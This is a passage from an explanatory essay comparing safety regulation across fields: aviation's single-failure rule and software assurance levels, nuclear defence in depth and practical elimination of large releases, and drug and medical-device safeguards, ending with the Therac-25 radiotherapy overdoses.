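For the other limit, engineers assume that the hidden fault has already happened. The chance of a further fault that would then cause a catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. Combinations 2 and 3 share a hidden fault, and either of two further faults would then be catastrophic. The rates of those two faults add up to three in 100,000 per hour, which is above the limit. More frequent checks cannot solve this, because the calculation already assumes the hidden fault. The designer has to find more reliable parts, make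 the hidden fault detectable when it happens, or add another layer of protection.

Both limits apply on top of the one-in-a-billion requirement, so a design cannot be at both limits at once. If the hidden fault has a probability of one in 1,000, the rate of the fault that would combine with it to cause a catastrophe can be no more than about one in a million per hour. The applicant must also show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The FAA illustrates this preference for more fault tolerance with the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004. The airliner's thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow an aeroplane after landing, could deploy in flight after two failures. The remedy was a third lock, so that a catastrophe would require three failures.

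Hidden faults also make safety depend on maintenance. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people aboard, after a poorly lubricated part of the mechanism that controls the aeroplane's pitch wore out. Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers must identify the checks needed to prevent such failures and list them among the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations.

The FAA had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to hidden faults in combinations of any size. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would burden designs in which several other failures would still have to occur before a catastrophe. The FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply. It expected the whole revision to cost manufacturers little because Europe had required almost the same thing since 2020.

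### Why software has levels instead of a failure rate

Engineers have no credible rate to enter in a fault tree for a programming mistake. The FAA classes mistakes in requirements, design or coding as errors, which may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. Redundancy may not protect against them, because three computers that run the same faulty program on the same inputs will produce the same wrong outputs.

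In a simple system, engineers can find errors by testing every state or inspecting the design. A complex system has too many states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which must be more rigorous the more harm a malfunction could do. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. It has five levels, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition down to Level E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. The objectives include tracing every requirement to code and having someone other than the author check the work.

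The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. One test makes both conditions true, and two more each make a different condition false while the other stays true. If the reversers deploy only in the first test, changing either condition alone has changed the outcome.

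Meeting Level A gives reviewers reason to assign a higher $p$, the probability from the previous section that software has no dangerous faults, but it does not produce a failure rate. So aviation relies on evidence about how people developed the software, which is neither an invariant nor a probability target.

### Where the rule gives way

Some parts of an airliner, such as the wings, cannot have a backup, so the structure is covered by rules other than section 25.1309. Those rules require it to tolerate damage, which means a cracked part must be able to carry its loads until inspectors find the crack. Most structural parts within systems must still meet the single-failure rule. For a few, including the main members of the landing gear and the control surfaces, the FAA accepts damage tolerance as a reason to assume that the part will not fail.

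That assumption depends on how well engineers understand cracks. In 1988, small cracks at many rivets joined up on Aloha Airlines Flight 243, and a large section of the cabin roof tore away in flight. The crew landed the aeroplane, but a flight attendant died. John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, uses this flight as the main case in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010), a paper on why some accidents are unavoidable.

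Engine rotors are another exception. Their heavy discs spin so fast that if one breaks up, the pieces can pass through the engine casing and the aeroplane. Designers must take precautions to minimise the hazard, but they don't have to rule out a catastrophe. For instance, they can keep vital lines apart so that one fragment is less likely to cut them all. Separate rules govern the engine's strength and testing. Similar arrangements apply to propeller debris.

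A stricter rule replaces the general one for jammed flight controls. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jams were extremely improbable, so the FAA stopped asking for a probability. Manufacturers must now assume that a jam will happen and show that the aeroplane can still fly and land safely. The exception is a jam immediately before touchdown, when there is no time to recover. In that case, they need only minimise the risk as far as practical. Brakes also have their own rule, under which a single failure may at most double the distance the aeroplane rolls before it stops.

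The FAA also takes some account of how rare outside events are. A cargo hold may have only one fire-protection system, so a fire and a single failure of that system could together destroy the aeroplane. The FAA can accept this if any single failure that disables the protection is remote, because it estimates that cargo fires occur about 3.5 times per 100 million flight hours. Engineers may also disregard a failure so implausible that any experienced person would agree it could not happen. They must judge this without using probabilities, so an applicant cannot avoid the single-failure rule by calculating that a failure is unlikely.

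The rule on thrust reversers shows how a weaker invariant can replace a stronger one. The older rule required an aeroplane to remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. Since 2024, manufacturers have been able to show instead that deployment is extremely improbable and cannot result from a single failure. One consultancy objected, citing three recent incidents. The FAA replied that it had already certified many designs this way and that no reverser had deployed in those incidents. Each was either a false warning or a failure of the primary lock, after which the secondary lock held. But the FAA also reported that a reverser did deploy in flight on a FedEx MD-11 in June 2023. The aeroplane's manufacturer had relied on controllability for some flight conditions and on reliability for the rest.

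The probability calculations exclude pilot error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify. Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload them. This assumption proved wrong in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### How much credit the rule deserves

Airliners have an excellent safety record. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board. Fatal accidents vary a lot from year to year, so a longer period is more informative. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012 to 2016.

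With flights averaging 90 minutes, the recent rate is about 1.2 fatal accidents per 10 million hours from all causes. The Concorde calculation allowed one per 10 million hours for aircraft systems alone. If systems still cause about a tenth of severe accidents, they cause about an eighth of the number allowed. This comparison is rough, because nobody has checked that the old proportion still applies, and some fatal accidents kill one person. It also doesn't show that any particular failure condition meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

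Much of the safety record depends on factors outside section 25.1309. In 2025 the most common accidents were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground, and IATA stresses runway design and ground handling as well as the aircraft. Over five years, jets operated by African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million flights, against 0.14 for airlines in North Asia. Those rates are based on only a few accidents a year, but airlines in both regions fly many of the same certified types, so the design rules can hardly explain an almost fortyfold difference.

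A deeper objection, made in *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024), is that engineers can never be certain that a test resembles real service in every way that matters, or that a model includes every way a system can fail. Even the most rigorous assessment may therefore contain errors that nobody can detect, so engineers should not be able to know in advance that a machine is almost perfectly reliable. Yet jetliners appear to be that reliable. Downer's explanation is that the industry learned from a vast amount of flying, and changed its designs so slowly that the lessons from one aeroplane still applied to the next. On this view, formal analysis gets credit for reliability that came mostly from experience.

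Redundant systems can fail together from a shared cause. If each of four engines had a one in 100,000 chance of stopping in a given hour, independently of the others, all four would stop in the same hour once in $10^{20}$ hours on average. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines, though the crew later restarted them. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of how it works in practice. The single-failure rule has the same weakness, because analysts can rule out only the shared causes they have thought of.

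The history of flying fits Downer's account. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of how airlines learn from near misses, reports 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The FAA's guidance also relies heavily on experience, including as its reason for keeping the one-in-a-billion limit. For simple, conventional equipment, the FAA may accept engineering judgement and a good service record on similar aeroplanes without any numerical analysis. For numerical analysis, it prefers failure rates from parts already in service.

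The best reply is that Downer's argument counts mainly against the calculated probability, and the single-failure rule does not depend on one. Engineers assume that each part will fail because they do not trust their estimate of how often it will. The rule also lets them learn from failures that do little harm. When the primary lock on a thrust reverser fails and the secondary lock holds, the airline repairs the fault and the manufacturer is warned of it. With only one lock, the same failure could destroy the aeroplane and kill everyone on board. Lauda Air shows the limit of this reply, since the industry learned that two locks were not enough only after a crash.

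We cannot tell from the record how much redundancy, slowly changing designs and close attention to accidents each contributed to safety, because airliners have had all three at once and nobody has operated a comparable fleet without one of them. The accidental deletion of the single-failure rule in 1970 doesn't provide a comparison either, because manufacturers kept following it. The rule and the experience seem most likely to depend on each other, because redundancy lets aeroplanes survive many of the failures their designers foresaw, and service reveals the ones they missed.

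If so, an industry that copied the rule without the experience could not expect aviation's results. Downer concludes that fully understanding why jetliners don't crash should make people doubt the safety of other technologies that supposedly almost never fail. Nuclear reactors are one example. There are only a few hundred in the world, of many designs, so their engineers have much less operating experience to learn from than aviation engineers, who have tens of millions of flights a year.

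## Nuclear power: layers of defence and accidents designed out

An airliner in trouble can land, and once it has stopped it no longer needs its engines or flight controls, but a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after its operators shut it down. A running reactor makes heat mainly by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This *decay heat* is 6% or 7% of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day. In a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 500 tonnes of water a day. If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils off and the fuel melts, so a shut-down reactor is safe to leave only as long as something keeps cooling it.

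Three barriers normally hold the radioactive material in a water-cooled reactor: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight building. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 guide to the design of new plants, defines two kinds of release that designers must prevent. A release is early if people outside the site need protection but the authorities are unlikely to provide it fully in time. A release is large, as in ONR's definition, if protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough. The IAEA lets each country decide how much radioactive material counts.

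### The design basis

The *design basis* of a plant is the set of accidents and hazards that its owner must show it can withstand. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid, and design safety systems to control each one. The NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the main American rules for reactors, extends the list to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. The IAEA expects accidents in the design basis to cause little or no radioactive release and no need to protect anyone outside the site. Analysts must show this using pessimistic assumptions.

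An owner generally can't avoid these requirements by arguing that a listed accident is improbable. But the NRC makes an exception for some effects of a burst pipe, such as the violent whipping of its broken ends. Designers may ignore these effects if the NRC accepts an analysis showing that the pipe is extremely unlikely to burst.

Deciding how large an earthquake or flood to include in the design basis is harder. The NRC requires designers to consider the most severe events on record for the site and its surroundings, and to add a margin because records are short and imprecise. For example, a flood that comes once in 1,000 years on average has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a century of records, but about a 6% chance of striking during a plant's 60 years of operation. The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 exceeded the plant's design basis. Where designers have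 little confidence in the estimated frequency of a natural hazard, the IAEA now advises them to test the plant against a level some margin above the design basis, without assigning a probability to that level.

Since 2012, IAEA standards have also required designers to consider *design extension conditions*, which are accidents more severe than those in the design basis or involving more failures. One example is a station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid supply and its main emergency generators. Analysts may use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions for these accidents. Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski point out in *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases* that the equipment for dealing with them need not have a backup for every component.

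### The nuclear single-failure criterion

Appendix A of the NRC's rules sets out general design criteria for nuclear plants. It defines a single failure as an event that stops a component from performing its safety function. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure, as they do for the FAA. A cooling or electrical system meets the single-failure criterion if it can still function after any one of its components fails.

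Emergency core cooling, for example, has to work after a pipe break even if the grid supply is down and one more component fails. If that component is one of the plant's two emergency generators, the other generator and the pumps it supplies must be able to cool the core by themselves. The system must also work after a pipe break and a single component failure when the grid is available but the plant's own power supply is not.

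Aviation's rule starts from a working aeroplane, whereas nuclear engineers assume that an accident is already under way and that there is a further failure in the system responding to it. The nuclear criterion is stricter in that respect, but it covers only the safety systems. A shattered reactor vessel would be a single catastrophic failure, and the NRC does not require a plant to survive it. The NRC requires the vessel and connected pipes to have an "extremely low probability" of rupture. Safety then depends on the quality of the part and on inspection, as it does with an airliner's wings.

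The criterion requires designers to assume that passive components, which work without moving, can fail in electrical systems. But it does not settle when they must assume the same of pipes and other passive parts that carry fluids. In August 2026 the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* still described the conditions for doing so as "under development".

A system can meet the criterion and still be unreliable, because the criterion puts no limit on how often each component fails. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If one failure in 20 has a cause that stops both, such as a repeated maintenance mistake, they fail together about once in 1,700 demands. A third identical pump would improve this only to about once in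 2,000, because the shared cause would stop that pump too. A pump of a different design might help much more.

The NRC therefore requires some diversity. Every reactor needs two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles, one of which must be control rods. The system that detects accidents needs diversity only "to the extent practical". The NRC also acknowledges in the introduction to the criteria that they do not yet fully cover redundant parts failing together for a systematic reason.

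Software makes this problem more pressing, as it does on airliners. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would require designers to address common-cause failures in safety systems, but would let them cite a very low likelihood of such a failure when arguing that the design is acceptable. In July 2026 the NRC went further and proposed to let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria within a licence application, without a separate exemption, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

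### Protection kept apart from control

A reactor's control system adjusts the plant from minute to minute. Its protection system shuts the reactor down and starts the emergency equipment when measurements pass set limits. The NRC requires engineers to keep the two separate, so that a fault that causes an accident does not also disable the response. If both systems relied on the same pressure gauge and it stuck at a normal reading, the control system might let the pressure rise and the protection system would not react.

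Engineers may still share some gauges between the systems, but if a shared gauge fails, the rest of the protection system must meet all the usual requirements, including that it still work if another part fails. For example, a system with three gauges might shut the reactor down when two of them show danger. If the shared gauge sticks at a normal reading, one more gauge failure would prevent the shutdown. With four gauges, two would still be working after both failures, which is enough to shut the reactor down.

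The protection system must also fail into a safe state, or another state that the NRC finds acceptable, if it loses power or is disconnected. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop into it when the power goes off.

Because of this separation, the control system does not have to be extremely reliable. If it causes one dangerous disturbance a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the reactor will face a disturbance without protection once in 10,000 years on average. Testers can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands for the protection system, but not a comparable figure for everything a control system does. However, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If the stuck gauge causes the disturbance and also prevents the protection system from detecting it, the chance that protection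 fails is close to one.

### Five levels of defence

*Defence in depth* extends the idea of separate protection to the whole plant and its surroundings. The IAEA divides it into five levels, each meant to work if the ones before it fail.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Sound design, high-quality construction, operating limits |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Monitoring, limiting and protection systems |
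| 3 | Control accidents before the core melts | Safety systems, extra equipment for rarer accidents, emergency procedures |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of a molten core | Equipment that protects the containment, guidelines for severe accidents |
| 5 | Protect people from a release | Emergency centres, plans for action on and off the site |

Countries differ on where the third level of defence ends and the fourth begins. Some assign every design extension condition to the fourth level, whether or not the core melts.

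Designers may not make one level weaker because another is strong. In particular, they must assume that the core can melt, and they must protect the containment against the results, even if their calculations show that melting is very unlikely. The IAEA's approach here resembles the FAA's rule on jammed flight controls.

Analysts use numbers to judge whether each level is reliable enough. The IAEA gives a typical goal for new plants of less than one core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If accidents serious enough to need the third level happen once in 100 reactor-years, the third level may fail in no more than one in 1,000 of them to meet the goal. If the containment then fails in one of every ten core melts, a large release happens once in a million reactor-years. Modro and colleagues propose assessing the levels similarly,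 using a diagram that traces how an accident passes from one level to the next.

The arithmetic no longer holds when one event weakens several levels. An earthquake might start the accident, cut power to the cooling pumps and block the evacuation roads. The IAEA acknowledges that full independence between levels may be hard to achieve, and requires it only as far as practicable. It insists most on independence for the equipment that deals with a molten core, which should be separate from the systems whose failure let the core melt. Even there, designers may use a generator intended for the fourth level to help prevent melting, provided it could still do its main job later.

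New plants must also have connections for portable generators and pumps, a requirement that the IAEA added after Fukushima. Crews have to be able to get this equipment running well before the plant loses the function it replaces. The IAEA therefore recommends regular drills, and suggests storing some of the equipment away from the reactors so that one disaster doesn't destroy both. It prefers permanently installed equipment for the first steps after an accident.

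### Practical elimination

Some accidents would defeat several levels at once. If the reactor vessel shattered, nothing would hold water around the fuel, and flying fragments or a pressure wave could break the containment. *Practical elimination* requires designers to deal with such accidents in advance, because no reasonable measure could limit the consequences afterwards. The IAEA, which dates the term to the early 1990s, made practical elimination a design requirement in 2012. The 2024 guide explains how to meet that requirement in a new water-cooled plant.

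The first step is to find the sequences of events that could cause an early or large release. Analysts list the physical effects that could break or bypass the containment, and they also follow each possible accident forward to see whether it leads to one of those effects. They must include refuelling and other periods when the containment may be open. The IAEA sorts the results into five groups.

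| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| The core is damaged at once and the containment fails early | A large pressurised component breaks, or the chain reaction runs out of control |
| The containment fails early in a core-melt accident | Hydrogen explodes, molten fuel falls into water and causes a large steam explosion, or molten fuel sprays out under pressure |
| The containment fails late | Molten fuel eats through the concrete base, or heat builds up inside for a long time |
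| Radioactive material bypasses the containment | A connected pipe leaks outside the building, or the core melts while the containment is open |
| Stored fuel is badly damaged | The spent-fuel pool loses its water |

Analysts may not leave any of these sequences off the list just because it seems unlikely. They can remove one if they show that reliable equipment would limit its consequences, in which case the fourth level of defence covers it.

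The designer must show that each remaining accident sequence is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The IAEA prefers the first. A claim of impossibility must rest on the laws of nature and the inherent properties of the reactor, not on active components or operator actions. A pump can stop and an operator can make a mistake, so an argument that relied on either could show only that the sequence is unlikely.

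An accident can be physically impossible in one reactor and only extremely unlikely in another. If a core melts while the cooling circuit is still at high pressure, the pressure can blow molten fuel into the containment, where it rapidly heats the air. In a pressurised heavy-water reactor, which holds its fuel in many separate tubes, the tubes would burst from the heat before much of the core melted. That would release the pressure, so the IAEA treats the accident as physically impossible. A reactor with a single large vessel relies instead on valves to release the pressure, and in some plants operators have to open them. Even dependable valves and operators can fail, so the designer can claim only that the accident is extremely unlikely.

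Designers can also make a sudden surge in the chain reaction physically impossible in an ordinary water-cooled reactor. They can arrange the core so that any rise in power slows the chain reaction. They still have to check every combination of temperature, pressure and power, and consider what happens if cold water, or water without the usual neutron-absorbing boron, enters the core. If the pipes can't deliver enough of this water to cause a surge, that accident is physically impossible too.

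Such proofs are possible only in very specific cases. In other cases, the designer has to show that an accident is extremely unlikely, relying mainly on the engineering. The safety measures need ample margins and must not all depend on the same equipment. Analysts vary their assumptions to check whether a small change would produce a much worse outcome, and whether operators would have enough time and information to act. Probability calculations support the engineering case but cannot replace it. Under the IAEA's guide, meeting a probability target does not by itself excuse a designer from further analysis or from adding other reasonably practicable measures.

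The safety case for the reactor vessel rests entirely on the first level of defence. The manufacturer has to choose the right steel, make the vessel as free of defects as possible and ensure that it can tolerate any that remain. Engineers must know how cracks grow in it, and the owner must inspect it throughout its life. Analysts may add a probability of fracture based on measurements of the metal, but they should not rely only on the number of past vessel failures.

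### Keeping stored fuel under water

The spent-fuel pool shows how a designer builds such a case. Used fuel gives off decay heat for years after it leaves the reactor, so plants store it under water. If the fuel lost that water and overheated, a large release would be unavoidable from a pool outside the containment. With the pool inside, burning hydrogen and molten fuel could eventually break the containment. The IAEA therefore requires an invariant, that an adequate layer of water covers the fuel at all times.

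The fuel could lose its water slowly or quickly. Suppose that the fuel in a pool produces 5 megawatts of heat and lies under 1,000 tonnes of water at 40°C. If cooling stops, the water takes about 14 hours to reach boiling point and another five days to boil away. A hose supplying about two litres a second would replace what boils off. To deal with slow losses, designers provide several independent means of cooling, reliable water-level gauges and ways to add water.

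A crack in the pool could remove those days of warning. The structure must therefore withstand every conceivable hazard, and its pipework must not be able to siphon the water out. Designers also prevent cranes from carrying heavy loads, such as fuel transport casks, over the stored fuel.

The finished safety case cannot show that the accident is physically impossible, because preventing it depends on pumps and people. But each measure addresses a particular way of losing the water, so a reviewer can ask what would happen if that measure failed. That would be much harder to do with only a calculated frequency.

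Hydrogen is more complicated, because one safety measure can interfere with another. Overheated fuel tubes react with steam and produce hydrogen, which can explode if it mixes with enough air. Boiling-water reactors have small containments, and operators replace the air in them with nitrogen while the reactor is running. Pressurised-water reactors have much larger containments, where designers usually install devices that gradually combine hydrogen with oxygen and need no power. Steam also helps to prevent an explosion, but cooling the containment to protect it from excess pressure condenses the steam and can make an explosion more likely. Analysts have to show that, throughout the accident, the gases will mix well enough to prevent dangerous pockets of hydrogen.

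Owners of older plants may have taken many of these precautions without proving practical elimination in the way the IAEA now recommends. The IAEA expects them to look for reasonable improvements at periodic safety reviews, but some features, such as a structure beneath the reactor vessel to catch a molten core, are hard to add to an existing building.

### The return of probability

An accident that is "extremely unlikely with high confidence" could still happen, so critics can fairly call the phrase a probability target without a number. In 2017, Modro and colleagues found no agreed figure. An earlier IAEA report had suggested that the newest designs could keep early or large releases below one per million reactor-years, at least for accidents that begin inside the plant. Modro and colleagues thought even this might be too frequent to count as practical elimination. At that rate, the world's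 roughly 420 power reactors would have one such release every 2,400 years on average.

The 2024 guide supplied much of the method they had found lacking, but it still sets no figure. The IAEA notes that countries differ on which accidents they list and on the evidence for excluding them. A design could therefore satisfy one regulator but not another, without either regulator being wrong.

Probability has less influence in practical elimination than in an ordinary target, though. If the limit is one in a million and the designer calculates one in ten million, the designer has no reason to do more under an ordinary target. Under practical elimination, the designer must still add any reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk, and must justify the engineering of each measure separately. This protects against an error in the calculation. Modro and colleagues also oppose relying purely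 on probability and see no justification for giving up the fifth level of defence. The IAEA keeps emergency planning too, so neither treats these accidents as impossible.

This reply only partly succeeds. If engineers show that an accident is physically impossible, they have an invariant, as long as the physics is right and the plant matches its design. Showing only that the accident is extremely unlikely gives them something closer to a probability judgement with engineering conditions attached. For the reactor vessel, this is weaker than aviation's single-failure rule, because one failure could still cause the catastrophe. Its protection therefore depends on how well engineers can judge that an accident is extremely unlikely, and their record with core damage offers some evidence about that.

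### Calculated and observed core damage

Analysts use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. The method combines the failure rates of parts with the ways failures can lead to an accident. A common goal is less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years for older reactors, and less than one in 100,000 for new ones.

In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, the world's power reactors have had three accidents that severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down. Some fuel also melted in smaller accidents, including those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The observed rate of core damage depends on which of these accidents are counted.

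| What to count | Number | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| All severe accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors with severe damage | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus the three smaller accidents | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

Even the lowest of these rates is ten times the goal for new plants, as critics of nuclear risk calculations point out, but the reactors that produced this record were old designs, and the older goal of one in 10,000 is the fairer comparison. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would bring two accidents on average, with about a one in three chance of three or more, so the record does not contradict the older goal. At one in 100,000, the goal for new plants, the chance of three or more would be only about one in 900, so the historical fleet as a whole was almost certainly not that safe.

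Defenders of the calculations also object to averaging over different reactors and decades. Chernobyl's reactor lacked a full containment, and its chain reaction could speed up when its cooling water boiled, which American design criteria do not allow. Owners elsewhere improved their plants after each accident. A modern reactor should therefore be safer than the historical average, for the same reason that a modern airliner is safer than one from 1959.

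Critics reply that anyone can explain away an accident once its cause is known. If analysts drop Chernobyl because of its design and Fukushima because of its sea wall, the remaining record contains only the failures they already understood. A risk assessment includes only the events its analysts thought of, and the next accident may begin with one they left out. Many assessments also treated each reactor separately, but at Fukushima one tsunami disabled several. The IAEA now tells designers to consider a hazard that strikes every reactor on a site.

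The two sides are partly answering different questions. The historical average is a poor estimate of the risk from a new reactor. But the record is a reason to distrust very low calculated figures, because the worst accidents exposed weaknesses in the assumptions behind such figures as well as in the plants. The gap between the historical rate and the rate expected of new designs is wider for large releases. Chernobyl and Fukushima each caused one, a rate of about one per 10,000 reactor-years. That is a hundred times the rate that the earlier IAEA report gave as achievable for new designs.

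More operating experience will not soon show whether core damage is as rare as one event in 100,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since 2011. By the rule of three, even a record without core damage over that time would show only that the rate is below about one in 2,000 reactor-years. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 700 years with today's number of reactors, and the designs would have to stay the same throughout.

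## Medicine: average benefit for drugs, interlocks for machines

Nuclear engineers have only a few hundred reactors to learn from, but doctors can learn from the millions of people who may take the same drug. Regulators therefore judge drugs mainly by their results in patients. They have little alternative, because biologists do not understand the body well enough to prove from a drug's chemistry that it will never kill anyone. Engineers understand how an X-ray machine works, and the standards for medical machines include design requirements similar to aviation's.

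### What a drug trial can miss

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug or a comparison, such as a dummy pill, and compare the groups' average results. Suppose that 10% of patients with a heart condition die within a year on the usual treatment and 8% die on the new drug. For every 1,000 patients, the drug saves 20 lives on balance. It may have saved 20 people and harmed nobody, or saved 25 and killed five. Researchers cannot tell which from the trial, because nobody can see how the same patient would have fared without the drug. The FDA can approve the drug in either case.

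In that example, the average at least includes any deaths that the drug causes. A trial of a hay fever drug measures sneezing, so it reveals a fatal reaction only if one happens during the trial. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a fatal reaction, the $3/t$ bound, with patients in place of hours, puts the rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If half of the 3,000 took a placebo, the bound rises to one in 500. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of causing no deaths in a trial of 3,000 users. It would then kill about 100 of the first million people to take it.

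Reactions that look like ordinary illness are even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.2%. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 18 with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Among a million patients, the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale.

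Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval, and can add warnings, restrict a drug's use or withdraw it. Rushby suggested a similar bootstrapping for aircraft, in which early service provides the evidence for later service. But a drug regulator knows in advance that some early users may die of reactions that the trials were too small to reveal.

### Two drugs with conditions attached

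Thalidomide went on sale in the late 1950s as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in roughly 10,000 babies. The FDA had not approved it then, but approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacies and patients joined a programme to keep it away from anyone pregnant. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception. They also had to take a pregnancy test before starting, every week for the first month, and at least monthly after that. Pharmacists could supply no more than 28 days' worth at a time.

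The programme works like an interlock, because a patient without a recent negative pregnancy test does not get the drug, but people and paperwork enforce the rule. It is weaker than a mechanical interlock because a test can miss a pregnancy that is only a few days old, and contraception can fail. The programme therefore combines several precautions.

Clozapine treats people with schizophrenia who still have symptoms on other medicines, and some who are at risk of suicide. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, which is sometimes fatal. Until 2025, American pharmacists could dispense it only if the prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient had enrolled in a central programme and the prescriber reported the patient's blood counts. According to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part on 24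 February 2025. It formally removed the programme that June.

The FDA (2025) decided that warnings and instructions on clozapine's label were enough, although the drug had not become safer. It found that the risk is greatest in the first months of treatment and never reaches zero, and it still recommends the same blood tests. But its review of 20 years of data found that prescribers understood the danger better than they had in 1989, when the drug was approved. Patients and caregivers also told a hearing in November 2024 that the programme sometimes hindered treatment.

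The programme could have caused more deaths than it prevented. As a hypothetical example, suppose that, among 10,000 patients, compulsory reporting prevents two deaths a year from infection that voluntary testing would not, and that paperwork interrupts treatment for 300 people. If one interruption in 100 leads to a suicide, the programme causes three deaths to prevent two, but if one in 300 does, it causes only one. A regulator has to estimate both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused to know whether the rule helps. Thalidomide's controls are easier to defend, because the unborn child gains nothing from the drug.

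### Design first, warnings last

For machines, the international standard *ISO 14971* tells manufacturers how to manage risk. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce any risk that is too high. They must consider the ways of reducing it in a fixed order:

1. make the design itself safe;
2. add protective measures to the device or to the way it is made;
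3. give users warnings, instructions and, where appropriate, training.

A heated blanket could burn an unconscious patient. The best solution is a heater too weak to burn anyone. If warming the patient takes a stronger heater, the manufacturer can add a separate switch that cuts the power at a set temperature. A label telling nurses to check the patient's skin is the last choice, because it protects the patient only if a nurse reads it and has time to act.

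*IEC 60601-1*, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, similarly to the single-failure rule, requires a machine to remain free of unacceptable risk when any one protection fails or any one abnormal condition arises. For instance, equipment connected directly to the heart may normally leak no more than 10 millionths of an ampere through the patient, and no more than 50 millionths if its earth wire breaks.

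A manufacturer may rely on a single protection if its chance of failing is negligible, as with heavily reinforced insulation. If one of two protections could fail without anyone noticing, the manufacturer has to show that the other is very unlikely to fail during the machine's service life. The standard is less absolute than the FAA's rule, which generally applies no matter how unlikely a single failure is. ISO 14971 is more flexible still, because the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and may weigh a risk it cannot practicably reduce against the device's medical benefit.

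### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

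The machine could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, or deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target and passed the X-rays through a thick filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much that the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger than in electron treatment. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. In a third position, a mirror and an ordinary light let the operator aim the machine with the beam off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient could receive a huge dose in less than a second.

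The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks. Its computer was added for convenience, and the machine could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of these protections, relying on software to position the turntable and check that it was in place. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the programs for the earlier machines.

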